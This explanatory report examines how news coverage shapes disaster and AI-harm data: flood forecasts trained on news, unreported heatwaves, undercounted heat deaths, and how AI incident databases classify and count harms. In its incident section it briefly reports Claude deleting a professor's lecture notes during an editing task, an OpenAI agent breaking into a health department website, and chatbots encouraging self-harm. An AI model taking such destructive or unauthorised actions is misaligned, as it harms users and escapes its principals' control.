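Each forecast covers a 20 by 20 km square, or 400 square kilometres, while most Groundsource records cover less than 50 square kilometres. A city can use an alert to prepare, but can't tell from it which streets will flood. Google also limits the forecasts to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, because news reports are denser there, so people in sparsely populated areas with little news coverage don't get forecasts either.

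### When a correct alert counts as a false alarm

Zlydenko and Cohen measured the precision of the alerts by checking them against Groundsource. If the model correctly predicts a flood that no newspaper covers, Groundsource has no record of the flood and the alert counts as a false alarm.

If we ignore errors in the records themselves, the effect is simple to calculate:

measured precision = true precision × share of correctly predicted floods that the news reported

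Suppose 60% of alerts are followed by a flood in each of two countries. If news outlets report 90% of those floods in one country and 30% in the other, the precision measured from news reports will be 54% in the first and 18% in the second. The forecast is equally good in both countries, but it looks three times as precise in the first because news outlets there report a larger share of the floods.

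Google's researchers knew about this problem and checked 100 random alerts per continent by hand. Many of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real floods, so the true precision is higher than the measured one. Their announcement doesn't include the size of the difference, which would also give a rough idea of how many floods the news misses. The audit presumably needed some evidence of each flood, so an alert for a flood that left no trace online would still count as a false alarm.

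The same gap may affect training. If the model treats every day without a report as a day without a flood, it learns to give low probabilities in places where floods happen but journalists don't write about them. Checking the alerts by hand wouldn't reveal this, because the model would issue few alerts in those places.

To measure recall, Zlydenko and Cohen used the floods in GDACS instead of their own dataset. This avoids testing the model only on floods found in the news, but it limits the test to major floods. They also left out countries with fewer than ten events in GDACS, including many in Africa, so nobody can say with much confidence how well the forecast works in those countries.

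For comparison, flash flood warnings from the US National Weather Service had a recall of 22% and a precision of 44% by the same measures. The precision is again an underestimate because some floods went unreported. If the news had covered 80% of the floods that the warnings correctly predicted, for example, the true precision would be 55%. Google's model had similar results in many of the countries that flood most often, and it did about as well in South America and Southeast Asia as in the richest countries.

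The comparison doesn't show that Google's model is as good as the American service. The researchers had to convert the official warnings into 20 km squares and 24-hour periods, which the service doesn't use, and the conversion may have made the warnings look worse. They also compared the model's results in some countries with the service's results in another. Still, the comparison makes the model's modest scores easier to interpret. Flash floods are hard to predict even with radar and professional forecasters, and many of the countries that now get Google's forecast had no such service before.

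### Could the same method work for heat?

All of Groundsource's results are about floods. Zlydenko and colleagues name droughts, landslides and avalanches as other hazards the method might suit. daily.dev's *google is using old news reports and ai to predict flash floods*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that the researchers also hope to extend the method to heatwaves, but gives no heatwave results. CLLMate, which pairs weather data with news, is closer to a news-trained heat forecast, though it covers environmental events in general.

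Heat would be harder to turn into data than flash floods. A flash flood is sudden, local and easy to see, and a reporter can say whether it happened, whereas heat builds up over days and spreads over whole countries. The French heatwave of June 2026 lasted 16 days and covered nearly all of the mainland, so a record of it as a single event would have exceeded Google's limits on both area and duration.

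Google used news reports to find out where floods had happened, because there were too few instruments to measure that. Reanalysis already shows where it was hot, so a heat forecast would need the news for impacts instead, such as deaths, power cuts and water shortages. These are harder to collect. A flooded street makes the news the same day, but most heat deaths show up only later, in estimates of excess deaths. Unreported events would also be a bigger problem, and a 2026 audit of heat reporting in 184 countries suggests how much bigger.

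Heat forecasts have one advantage over flood forecasts because many countries count all deaths, whatever the cause. Researchers could train a model on news reports, then test its forecasts against excess deaths instead of more news. That would let them confirm a correct forecast of a deadly week even if no journalist had written about it.

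## How much extreme heat goes unreported, and where?

In early 2020, the disaster database EM-DAT listed only two heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths in total. It listed 83 in Europe since 1980, with more than 140,000 deaths. The climate scientists Luke Harrington and Friederike Otto made this comparison and discuss it in Carbon Brief's *Why Africa's heatwaves are a forgotten impact of climate change* (2020).

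Observations and climate models both show that sub-Saharan Africa is a hotspot for heatwaves, so cooler weather can't explain the gap. From January to April 1992, a large part of southern Africa, including Mozambique, Zimbabwe and most of South Africa, was more than 3 °C hotter than average. The heat is clear in the ERA5 climate reanalysis, but the University of Oxford's *Climate concern* (2020) reports that the EM-DAT disaster database has no entry for it. Harrington and Otto also found no documented impacts.

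EM-DAT's entry rules help explain why some heatwaves are missing from the database. According to *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), an event qualifies with reports of at least ten deaths or 100 people affected, a declared state of emergency, or a call for international help. A heatwave can kill thousands and still not qualify if nobody estimates the deaths.

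Harrington and Otto suggest other reasons. The heat of 1992 came with a severe drought, which was easier to recognise as a disaster. In many poor countries, aid organisations rather than governments report on disasters, and these organisations have little contact with weather services. Western research institutes run most of the global databases, which biases the data towards events in Western countries.

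In *Deadly under-the-radar heatwaves ravaging Africa* (Hood, 2020), Otto said the main problem was a lack of data on impacts, such as hospital deaths and power failures, rather than on the weather. Without impact data, nobody knows whether a warning in a given country should start after one day above 40 °C or after five.

A single hospital's records can reveal deaths that may be linked to heat. In April 2024, the temperature reached 48.5 °C in Kayes, Mali. *Heat Through the eyes of the most vulnerable* states that the Gabriel Touré hospital in Bamako recorded 102 deaths around that time, and that reports suggested heat had contributed to many of them.

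EM-DAT gives figures from the United Nations and governments priority over those from news agencies, so we can't tell from its gaps whether newspapers missed the same heatwaves. To find out, we have to compare news reports with the temperature record.

### Comparing news with temperatures in 184 countries

*Missed Reports of Extreme Heat Events Exacerbate Vulnerability and Losses*, a 2026 preprint by Liang, Yang and colleagues, found that 63.38% of extreme heat events from 2015 to 2024 went unreported in the news.

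The researchers collected articles in 40 languages from 239 news sites. After they removed duplicates, 2,112,478 articles remained, and they turned these into data in three steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and outdated language model, checked each article for unusual heat, consequences of the heat, and a specific place. An article passed if it had at least two of the three. Measured against human labels, this screening had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.94.
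2. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, translated the articles into English and extracted the dates, temperatures, places and types of impact.
3. The same company's software matched the place names to coordinates, and people checked the 6.8% of records that were ambiguous.

This produced 210,525 records. Reviewers checked a sample against the articles and found that 3.4% needed a substantive correction, most often to the date. Google's team, which applied a different test, found 18% of its flood records too inaccurate to use.

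Liang and colleagues identified heatwaves from daily maximum temperatures in ERA5. They set a separate threshold for each grid square and each day of the year, at the 90th percentile of temperatures around that date between 1985 and 2014. They counted five or more consecutive days above the threshold as a heatwave, and treated two hot spells no more than two days apart as one.

They then divided the decade into 40 quarters. For every square and quarter, they checked whether ERA5 showed a heatwave and whether the news reported one, which gives four combinations:

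| | ERA5 shows a heatwave | ERA5 shows no heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| **News reports one** | Counts as reported | Dropped from the analysis |
| **News reports none** | Counts as unreported | Kept, but doesn't affect the ratio |

The *reporting ratio* is the share of quarters with a heatwave that also have a news report of one. If ERA5 shows heatwaves in 20 of a square's 40 quarters, and the news reported a heatwave in 5 of those 20, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. This is the recall of the news if ERA5 is taken as the record of real heatwaves.

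### What did the dropped reports contain?

Liang and colleagues dropped reports of heat where ERA5 showed no heatwave because the articles might not be about heat, or the place or date might not match. This makes sense for calculating the ratio, which could otherwise rise above 1. But the researchers could have counted those reports separately, and some probably described dangerous heat that the study's definition of a heatwave excludes.

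A four-day heatwave doesn't qualify, however hot it is. Humidity doesn't count either, although it makes heat more dangerous.

Nature Asia (2026) summarises a study of extreme heat that lasts for hours, some of which occurs on days that a daily average or maximum wouldn't class as hot. More than three quarters of all exposure to this hours-long heat is in poor and middle-income countries. If building workers collapsed during extreme heat that a model based on daily temperatures missed, a newspaper might still report it.

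This is the only one of the four combinations that could show what news reports add to a temperature model, while the other three can show only how well the reports match the model.

### Does the news really miss 63% of extreme heat?

The 63% figure depends heavily on what counts as extreme heat. The threshold changes with the season, so an unusually warm winter week counts as a heatwave. In Moscow, five January days slightly above freezing could probably qualify.

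A threshold set relative to normal temperatures can classify weather as a heat wave even when it isn't dangerously hot. *Heat wave occuring from February 23 2026 to April 16 2026*, from an automated catalogue by the Japanese research agency JAMSTEC, describes an event centred near the northern Caspian Sea. At one point the temperature was 22.3 °C above normal, but the maximum was only 27.7 °C, so a newspaper that didn't report the event as dangerous heat would have missed little.

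Using a seasonal threshold to identify heatwaves isn't a good way to measure how often the news misses heat that endangers people, because it also counts unusual warmth in winter. The threshold isn't a mistake, since winter warmth can matter for crops or snow, and *Capturing invisible heat*, from UNDRR, points out that heatwaves have no universal definition.

The published ratios also show how common these heatwaves are. One square in the Solomon Islands has a ratio of 0.0370. With at most 40 quarters, only the fraction 1/27 rounds to this, so ERA5 showed a heatwave in 27 of the 40 quarters and the news reported one in a single quarter. Where the temperature barely changes through the year, a degree or so of extra warmth may be enough to cross the threshold. If two thirds of quarters contain a heatwave, many of the heatwaves are probably not very dangerous.

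Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two stricter thresholds. The new national ratios correlated strongly with the original ones (above 0.91), and more than 80% of countries stayed in the same fifth of the ranking. But these comparisons don't test the 63% figure. If the ratio rose by 0.2 in every country, the correlation would be perfect even though the news would be missing far fewer heatwaves. They don't report how much the level of the ratios changed under the stricter thresholds, or any test limited to the hot season.

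Another problem is that the ratio doesn't account for how many people live in each square, so a heatwave over an almost empty forest counts as much as one over a city of the same area. According to the abstract, equatorial Africa and small island states are among the places with the most under-reporting, but so are the Amazon basin and regions near the poles. Weighting each square by its population would show how many people experienced heat that the news didn't cover, which seems more useful for preventing deaths.

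### Which newspapers did the researchers check?

The 239 sites average about 1.3 per country, but they are unevenly distributed. The published list includes six sites from Chile and five from Kazakhstan, and none based in Kiribati or Tuvalu.

This matters because some of the lowest ratios come from those two countries. All 17 squares listed for Kiribati have a ratio of zero. Journalists elsewhere in the Pacific could have covered the heat there, and the list of news sites includes New Zealand's public broadcaster, which reports on the region. But we can't conclude from the zeros that Kiribati's own journalists ignored the heat, because Liang and colleagues didn't check any news sites based there.

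The abstract exaggerates in calling this the most comprehensive global and local news coverage. A provincial paper or local-language radio station may cover a heatwave that a national newspaper misses. Google's Groundsource, by contrast, didn't depend on a fixed list of outlets.

### Circles, quarters and grid squares

Liang and colleagues treat an article about a city as covering a single point on the map. An article about a province or country covers a circle of equal area, centred on the middle of that province or country.

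As a result, vague articles count as covering more area than precise ones. Mali's area is about 1.24 million square kilometres, so an article about heat in Mali marks a circle with a radius of roughly 630 km as reported. That circle contains more than a thousand squares on ERA5's grid, whereas an article about heat in Bamako marks only one square. If the whole country is hot and the only article is about Bamako, nearly all of Mali counts as unreported, even though a newspaper covered the heatwave.

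News reports are also matched to heatwaves only by quarter. If a newspaper reports a hot week in July and ERA5 shows a heatwave in September, the quarter counts as reported, even if nobody wrote about the September heatwave.

The researchers tested both choices. Making the circles 50% larger or smaller changed national ratios by less than 0.027 on average, and using months or half-years instead of quarters changed them by less than 0.031. These checks are more reassuring than those for the temperature threshold because they compare levels.

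The size of the squares is less clear. The text describes a grid of 0.25 degrees, but the squares in the published table are about 2 degrees apart. Squares 2 degrees wide would cover 64 times the area, or about 49,000 square kilometres each near the equator. One article about a town could make that whole area count as reported. But a heatwave anywhere in the larger square might also count as a detection, which would add to the number of heatwaves that could go unreported. The supplement doesn't explain the difference in grid size or show how the 63.38% was calculated from the ratios.

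The 63% figure shouldn't be treated as the share of dangerous heatwaves that the news misses. Warm winters, empty regions and the short list of outlets push it up, while large circles and loose timing push it down. The true share is probably lower for dangerous heat in places where many people live.

The geographical pattern is more credible than the percentage, because EM-DAT and Groundsource also have far fewer records from Africa than expected, and neither uses this list of newspapers. The evidence for particular countries is weaker. In Mauritania, for example, the listed ratios range from 0.10 to 0.50, and the only Mauritanian outlet on the list is *Le Calame*.

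### Why do some countries report less?

Liang and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict a country's reporting ratio from characteristics such as income, internet use, climate and vulnerability to climate change. The model explained about 74% of the variation in that ratio among countries held back for testing. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show which characteristics cause the gaps. Poor countries may have fewer reporters, but they may also have fewer outlets that the researchers could find and search.

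The abstract also links under-reporting to linguistic distance from dominant languages. That's plausible, but the measure of distance seems badly flawed. According to the supplement, the researchers compared the names of languages letter by letter, after removing accents. "Danish" becomes "Spanish" with two changes, so Danish would count as 71% similar to Spanish. Similarity between names is a poor guide to how easily news crosses a language barrier.

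The preprint also projects that by 2050, under a very high-emissions scenario, economic losses from heat will be 60.09% higher and deaths 46.40% higher in the highly vulnerable, badly reported countries than in better-reported ones. These projections assume that an extra hot day costs the same share of GDP and kills the same share of people in every country. They therefore show where a climate model projects more hot days, but can't show whether poor reporting makes those days more harmful.

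### Deaths that go uncounted even in rich countries

Even if newspapers reported every heatwave, they could still miss most heat deaths. The United States has many journalists and good weather data, but its death records rarely list heat.

The American public broadcaster NPR worked with Boston University to estimate how many heat deaths are missing from death certificates (NPR, 2026). Between 2018 and 2025, certificates listed heat as a cause or contributing factor in about 1,700 deaths a year, while the new estimate is about 9,000. If the estimate is right, death certificates capture about 19% of heat deaths.

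The researchers used weekly deaths from all causes in 530 counties, which hold about 73% of the population, and left out 2020 because of the pandemic. They estimated how deaths changed during unusually hot weeks and the week after each. Then they counted the extra deaths at temperatures above the point where each state has the fewest deaths, and scaled the result up to the whole mainland.

Some of the gap may arise because the estimate includes deaths in moderately warm weeks, when a doctor would have little reason to attribute a death to heat. Counting only deaths in extreme temperatures would give a smaller number, as with the two baselines for Spain described earlier. But NPR's partners at Boston University consider their estimate conservative.

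The undercount varies a lot between states:

- In Michigan, the estimate is more than 100 deaths a year, ten times the official number.
- In Massachusetts, it's more than 60, compared with about 5 in official records.
- In Florida, it's more than 1,900, about 40 times the official number.

As in France, the death certificate often names only the illness that the heat made worse. NPR's *He died in a sweltering house* (2026) describes a 27-year-old man whose family's cooler broke in June 2024, and whose mother couldn't afford to repair it. The temperature passed 100 °F (38 °C) nearly every day that month. He began to have heart trouble, and his mother found him dead on the morning of his doctor's appointment. NPR considers this a likely heat death that the official count missed.

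Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, is much better at finding heat deaths. Its investigators ask whether the air conditioning worked, whether the person could pay the electricity bill, and whether they took medicines that make heat more dangerous. Even there, the early numbers are far too low. The county raised its 2022 toll fivefold, to 425 deaths, and Scientific American's *The U.S. Undercounts Climate-Driven Deaths* reports that the revised figure is still a lower bound.

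Careful counting can make one place look unusually deadly. Official figures show very few heat deaths in the counties around Los Angeles and Houston, but NPR's model estimates hundreds a year in each. A reporter who relied on the official figures would conclude that heat kills people mainly in Phoenix. Better counting also partly explains why the national total rose from about 700 a year before 2018 to 1,700 afterwards, so the increase exaggerates how much deadlier heat has become.

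The reporting ratio doesn't capture any of this, because it counts a heatwave as reported once one article covers it, even if that article is only about a record temperature. A Canadian review described by Resilience found that coverage of extreme heat tends to focus more on records and infrastructure damage than on health effects and the people most at risk. Otto explains in Africanews' *Global Heat Report* (2025) that people die in hospitals or in badly insulated homes, where nobody sees them.

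News published during a heatwave also tends to contain early, low death tolls. Initial reports put deaths from the 2003 European heatwave at 15,000, and later analysis put them nearly five times higher, according to The Nation (2026), but the early figure still circulates.

Statistical estimates can correct the news where governments keep good death records, but many countries with little news coverage lack such records. One major global estimate takes its relationship between heat and deaths from nine countries and applies it to 204, according to SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data*. South Africa is the only African country among the nine. Another estimate uses data from 43 countries. Global estimates for much of the Sahel are therefore extrapolated from people with different housing, health care and experience of heat, and there may be no news reports or death records to check them against.

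### Sudden disasters get more attention

Journalists also prefer some kinds of disaster to others. Eisensee and Strömberg found that only about 10% of 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 got any coverage on the evening news of four American television networks.

To have the same chance of news coverage as a volcanic eruption, a drought would have to kill an estimated 40,000 people for every person killed by the eruption. An African disaster would need an estimated 40 times as many deaths as an Eastern European one of similar type and size.

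The exact numbers depend on a statistical model and on American television coverage from decades ago. Droughts also differ from heatwaves, though both develop slowly and leave little to film. The sample came from EM-DAT, so African heatwaves missing from that database couldn't be counted among those television ignored. The study therefore probably understates how much the networks missed.

Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, used 135 million articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries to measure foreign coverage of disasters. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got the most coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures got less. Coverage was also strongly related to the number of deaths, which further disadvantages heat because its death toll is usually unknown at first.

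Eisensee and Strömberg also found that the first television story usually appears within days of a disaster, and that the chance of coverage then falls quickly for about 20 days. By the time researchers have estimated the deaths from a heatwave, most journalists may have stopped covering it.

Some gaps in coverage are due to chance. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Gaps like this reduce recall. Collecting news over many years makes them less of a problem because they don't consistently exclude the same people, but it doesn't correct the preference for covering volcanoes over droughts.

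Adding scientific papers to the news wouldn't fix the geographical bias either. *Global synthesis of peer-reviewed articles reveals blind spots in climate impacts research* screened more than 59,000 papers on the effects of floods, storms, droughts and other climate hazards. Disasters in low-income countries had to cause about 16 times as many deaths as those in high-income countries to get the same scientific attention. After adjusting for how many people the hazards could reach, the paper found under-reporting in about 32% of countries in the Global South and 16% of those in the Global North.

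These gaps look larger or smaller depending on what researchers compare the reports with. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news about landslides with EM-DAT, a database of reported disasters, and with a map of landslide hazard. The share of countries in the Global South that got less coverage than expected was 11.67% against EM-DAT and 21.67% against the hazard map. EM-DAT can miss the same events as the news, which makes the news look more complete than it is. The hazard map is a better check because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a landslide.

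## How do AI incident monitors find harms in the news?

To find out when a deployed system has hurt someone, AI researchers mostly start from public databases of AI incidents, which take nearly all their entries from news reports. They have nothing like a climate reanalysis or a national death register to use instead.

Researchers often use three AI incident monitors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software that runs every day to find events. Editors research and write the entries in the AI Incident Database. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has human editors, but it covers other algorithms and automated systems as well as AI.

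### One professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a routine editing task. Claude deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes and his syllabus, though the files turned out to be recoverable. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists this as an AI incident under the date 9 November 2026. To be listed, the story had to pass through several steps described in the OECD's methodology, and it could have been lost or miscounted at any of them.

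The OECD's monitor gets its news from Event Registry, a company that groups articles on the same story into clusters called events and tags each event with concepts. The monitor takes only events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".

A story about Claude deleting files is easy to tag, but some AI harms are harder to recognise. A former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases to track his wife, an ex-girlfriend and his romantic rivals. The source's headline doesn't mention AI. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the database's front page, lists the case as Incident 1697 because he reportedly used a system that reads licence plates. A monitor that relies on tags could easily miss this case.

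Next, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or OECD AI hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both models are outdated. Filtering with the small model first saves money, but if it wrongly removes an event, the larger model cannot correct the mistake. The small model might have removed a summary about a professor who got his files back because the event looked too trivial.

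The same two models then classify each article in the event separately, from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If the models first label an event an incident but label two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles qualifies, the monitor drops the event. Classifying each article protects against a misleading summary, but two opinion pieces about what might go wrong next could outvote the one article that reports an injury. In Baude's case, articles that stressed the recovery could have led the monitor to label the incident a near miss.

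Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then writes the title, summary and details such as the country and the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its country. For Baude, it recorded economic or property harm to "consumers".

The model writes these details when the monitor adds the entry, and the OECD doesn't describe any later update. If the first reports understate the harm, as they often do in heatwaves, the entry may never be corrected.

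Models can also drop caveats when they extract details from articles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to extract what companies and others did after AI incidents. A second model checked 375 extracted statements against the articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or who made the claim, which can make an allegation look like a fact. Errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

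### Merging reports of the same event

Before adding an entry, the monitor checks whether it already has one for the same event. It turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then compares the lists by *cosine similarity*, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The o3-mini model then checks whether any of the ten closest existing entries covers the same event.

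When monitors group articles into incidents, they sometimes create duplicate entries or combine unrelated stories. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's monitor added two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000, both attributing it to fears that AI would break Bitcoin's encryption. The next day, it combined three separate stories in one entry: a Samsung robot due to appear at a trade fair, Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from the Chinese company Norinco.

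The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If a newspaper had run a column about Baude's lost notes two weeks later, the monitor might have counted the loss twice.

An Australian case shows how this can distort the dates. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. The monitor lists an incident about the breach under 10 November, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response. The breach is therefore either counted twice, if the monitor already had an entry from June, or recorded about five months late.

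### What does one entry stand for?

The monitor's total includes OECD AI hazards as well as incidents. Of 37 entries from 9 and 10 November and 4 and 5 December 2026, 19 were incidents and 18 were hazards. Incidents fell from 13 of 20 entries in November to 6 of 17 in December. At least four of the December hazards were reactions to the same warnings about AI and encryption.

Many of the hazards are only warnings. One entry is about Bill Gates urging the US Congress to regulate AI, and another is about the investor Jaan Tallinn warning of human extinction. Counting these together with events such as a self-driving car running a red light makes the number of hazards partly a measure of how often well-known people talk about AI.

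Some of the labels also look wrong under the OECD's own definitions. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a scammer who had used AI-generated photos. The monitor labels this an incident, although its explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted". It labels an entry on cybercrime in Hyderabad a hazard, with the explanation that no actual harm has occurred, although the entry's summary mentions significant financial fraud.

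Incidents also vary widely in size. Baude's recovered notes count as one incident, and so do AI-enabled frauds in Brazil with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is also a single incident, based on a year-end article about deepfakes (realistic fake images, voices or videos). According to the entry, the number of deepfakes grew by nearly 900% in 2025.

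### How accurate is the classifier?

Nobody seems to have published a test of the OECD classifier's precision or recall. The methodology explains the steps in detail but gives no error rates. It may also be out of date, since the explanations in recent entries refer to two categories that the methodology doesn't list, "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

Such a test is feasible. *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset of AI incidents drawn from news, reports a precision of 0.955 and a recall of 0.972 for identifying risks in a sample of 2,000. The recall covers only news the researchers had already collected, so it doesn't account for harms that journalists never wrote about. The same figures would still be useful for the OECD's monitor.

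We can't assume that the OECD's precision is as high, because real incidents are a tiny fraction of what its software reads. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 AI events on a given day are real incidents or hazards. If a classifier finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980, it will flag 19 real events and about 10 false ones, so its precision will be about 66%.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how many entries describe distinct harms. They used a language model to screen the monitor's records up to early September 2026 for actual harm that an AI system had contributed to, then merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents that weren't already in the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. At its recent pace, the monitor would have had around 17,000 entries by then, so if they screened all of them, a little over a third remained as separate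 incidents. Most of the rest were probably hazards, duplicates or events with no real harm, but some were real incidents that the other databases already had.

### Ten a day or thirty?

The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many incidents or hazards the monitor detects each day. One is around 10, from about 1,000 AI events, and the other is an average of 30.

Both figures may have been right at different times, and the lower one is probably left over from an earlier version of the page. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* reports that the monitor added about 330 entries a month in 2025, or about 11 a day. Between 10 November and 5 December 2026, the total rose from about 18,935 to 19,660, or about 29 entries a day.

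The amount of news the monitor takes in is also unclear. According to the methodology, Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, but an older OECD post announcing the monitor describes 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. One of the pages may have confused articles with sources, since both use the figure 150,000.

### Editors instead of software

The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also look for incidents themselves, including old ones.

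For example, Atherton, who edits the database, came across reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around Kosovo's election. He then searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had barely covered. As a result, about 15 of the 148 entries are about Kosovo. Similar searches had covered news and fact-checking sites across southeastern Europe in the previous three months (AI Incident Database, 2026).

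An editor who chooses to look for incidents in a particular country can close a coverage gap that automated searches of prominent outlets would leave open. But this also makes the numbers useless for comparing countries. Kosovo, for example, stands out partly because an editor decided to look there. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as frequencies.

The number of new entries is an equally poor guide to how many incidents happened in a period. Only about 56 of the 148 new entries have an incident date between May and July 2026. One of the others is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead.

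Long delays are common across all three databases. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date on its database entry, in cases where they knew both. The middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers treated a harm dated only to a month or year as starting on the first day of that period. Still, many harms had clearly gone on for months before the date on their entry.

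Editors can use judgement that the OECD's software lacks. They can connect a lawsuit to the injury that led to it a year earlier, and they write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most titles to show that the claims are uncertain. But a small group of editors can't read all the world's news every day, and their interests affect what they find.

AIAAIC's entries record who developed and deployed a system, what it was for, what harm it did and how people responded, along with a short account and links to the sources. AIAAIC also covers systems that aren't AI, so it could include cases that a strict AI database might leave out, such as a welfare office wrongly cutting people's benefits with a simple formula.

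### Why the totals differ

Popchanovska and colleagues took one article for each entry they used from the three databases, which gives a rough comparison of size:

| | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds events | Daily automated search | Submissions and editors' research | Human editors |
| What it collects | AI incidents and OECD AI hazards | AI incidents | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
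| Entries in the sample | 7,027 | 1,200 | 1,478 |

The OECD's number is the largest mainly because software can process far more articles than people can. The OECD also includes hazards and can create a new entry when an old story returns to the news. The AI Incident Database counts as one incident a harmful event or an ongoing episode, including any later lawsuits.

Adding the three numbers would count some incidents more than once. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove duplicates between databases because they were studying responses to incidents rather than counting harms. Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicates and got 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026.

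Even in a perfectly merged list, the entries wouldn't be comparable, because one entry can cover a single case and another can cover many. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, which represented two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some of the 2025 entries were about warnings or company statements covering many users, so the number of entries is a very poor guide to the number of people involved.

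### Rising counts and falling shares

The OECD (2026) reported in a January 2026 conference talk that its monitor was finding a rising number of AI incidents. Some of the increase could come from better detection, because the monitor's current method dates only from November 2024. The OECD has been using this method to relabel earlier entries, which were found by older machine-learning software. Relabelling can remove entries that never belonged there, but it may not recover events that the old software missed.

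The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. That share rose for some themes, fell for some and fluctuated for others.

A theme's share of reports can fall even as the number of reports about it rises. Suppose privacy accounted for 20 of 100 monthly reports in one year and 45 of 300 a few years later. The number of privacy reports would have more than doubled, but their share would have dropped from 20% to 15% because reports on other subjects grew faster.

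The same arithmetic applies to AI incidents as a share of all AI news. If 10 of 1,000 AI events a day are incidents or hazards, the share is 1%. If the monitor later finds 30 among 4,000, the count has tripled but the share has fallen to 0.75%. The OECD says on its website that the share has gone down, but in the January talk it called the share stable. The two statements may cover different periods.

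The share of AI news that covers harm depends partly on how much journalists write about product launches, company results and political speeches. If they write twice as much about chip companies' profits, the share falls even if AI causes just as much harm as before.

The raw count has a different problem. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, it mixes how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. In simplified form:

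reported incidents = amount of use × harm rate × share of harms reported

If AI use doubled and journalists became 50% more likely to report any given harm, the number of reports would triple even if AI was as dangerous per use as before. Reports would also triple if AI became three times as harmful per use while use and reporting stayed the same, so readers can't tell from the monitor's count which of these happened.

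## What do news reports reveal that benchmarks and company documents miss?

The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to how dangerous AI is, but a single report can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had tested for. Researchers could measure how often this happens by checking how the systems in a sample of incidents had scored on safety benchmarks before release. Nobody seems to have done this. Researchers have instead asked what kind of failure led to each harm, and whether developers had mentioned the risk in their documents.

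### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or posed a credible risk of doing so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates but acknowledge that some entries may still describe related events.

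They gave each incident up to three labels: the harm to the child, the wider harm to society, and the *failure mode*, the most immediate way things went wrong. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements.

The largest group of harms to children, with 475 incidents, concerned their dignity and how others depicted them. Most of these involved sexualised images (316) or sexual exploitation (131). Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including compulsive use (79) and self-harm (69). Only 85 involved physical harm.

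The failure modes fell into four groups:

| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of a setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Handling of personal data | 59 | 4% | Privacy leaks |

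Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to anticipate the harms most often documented for children. This is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

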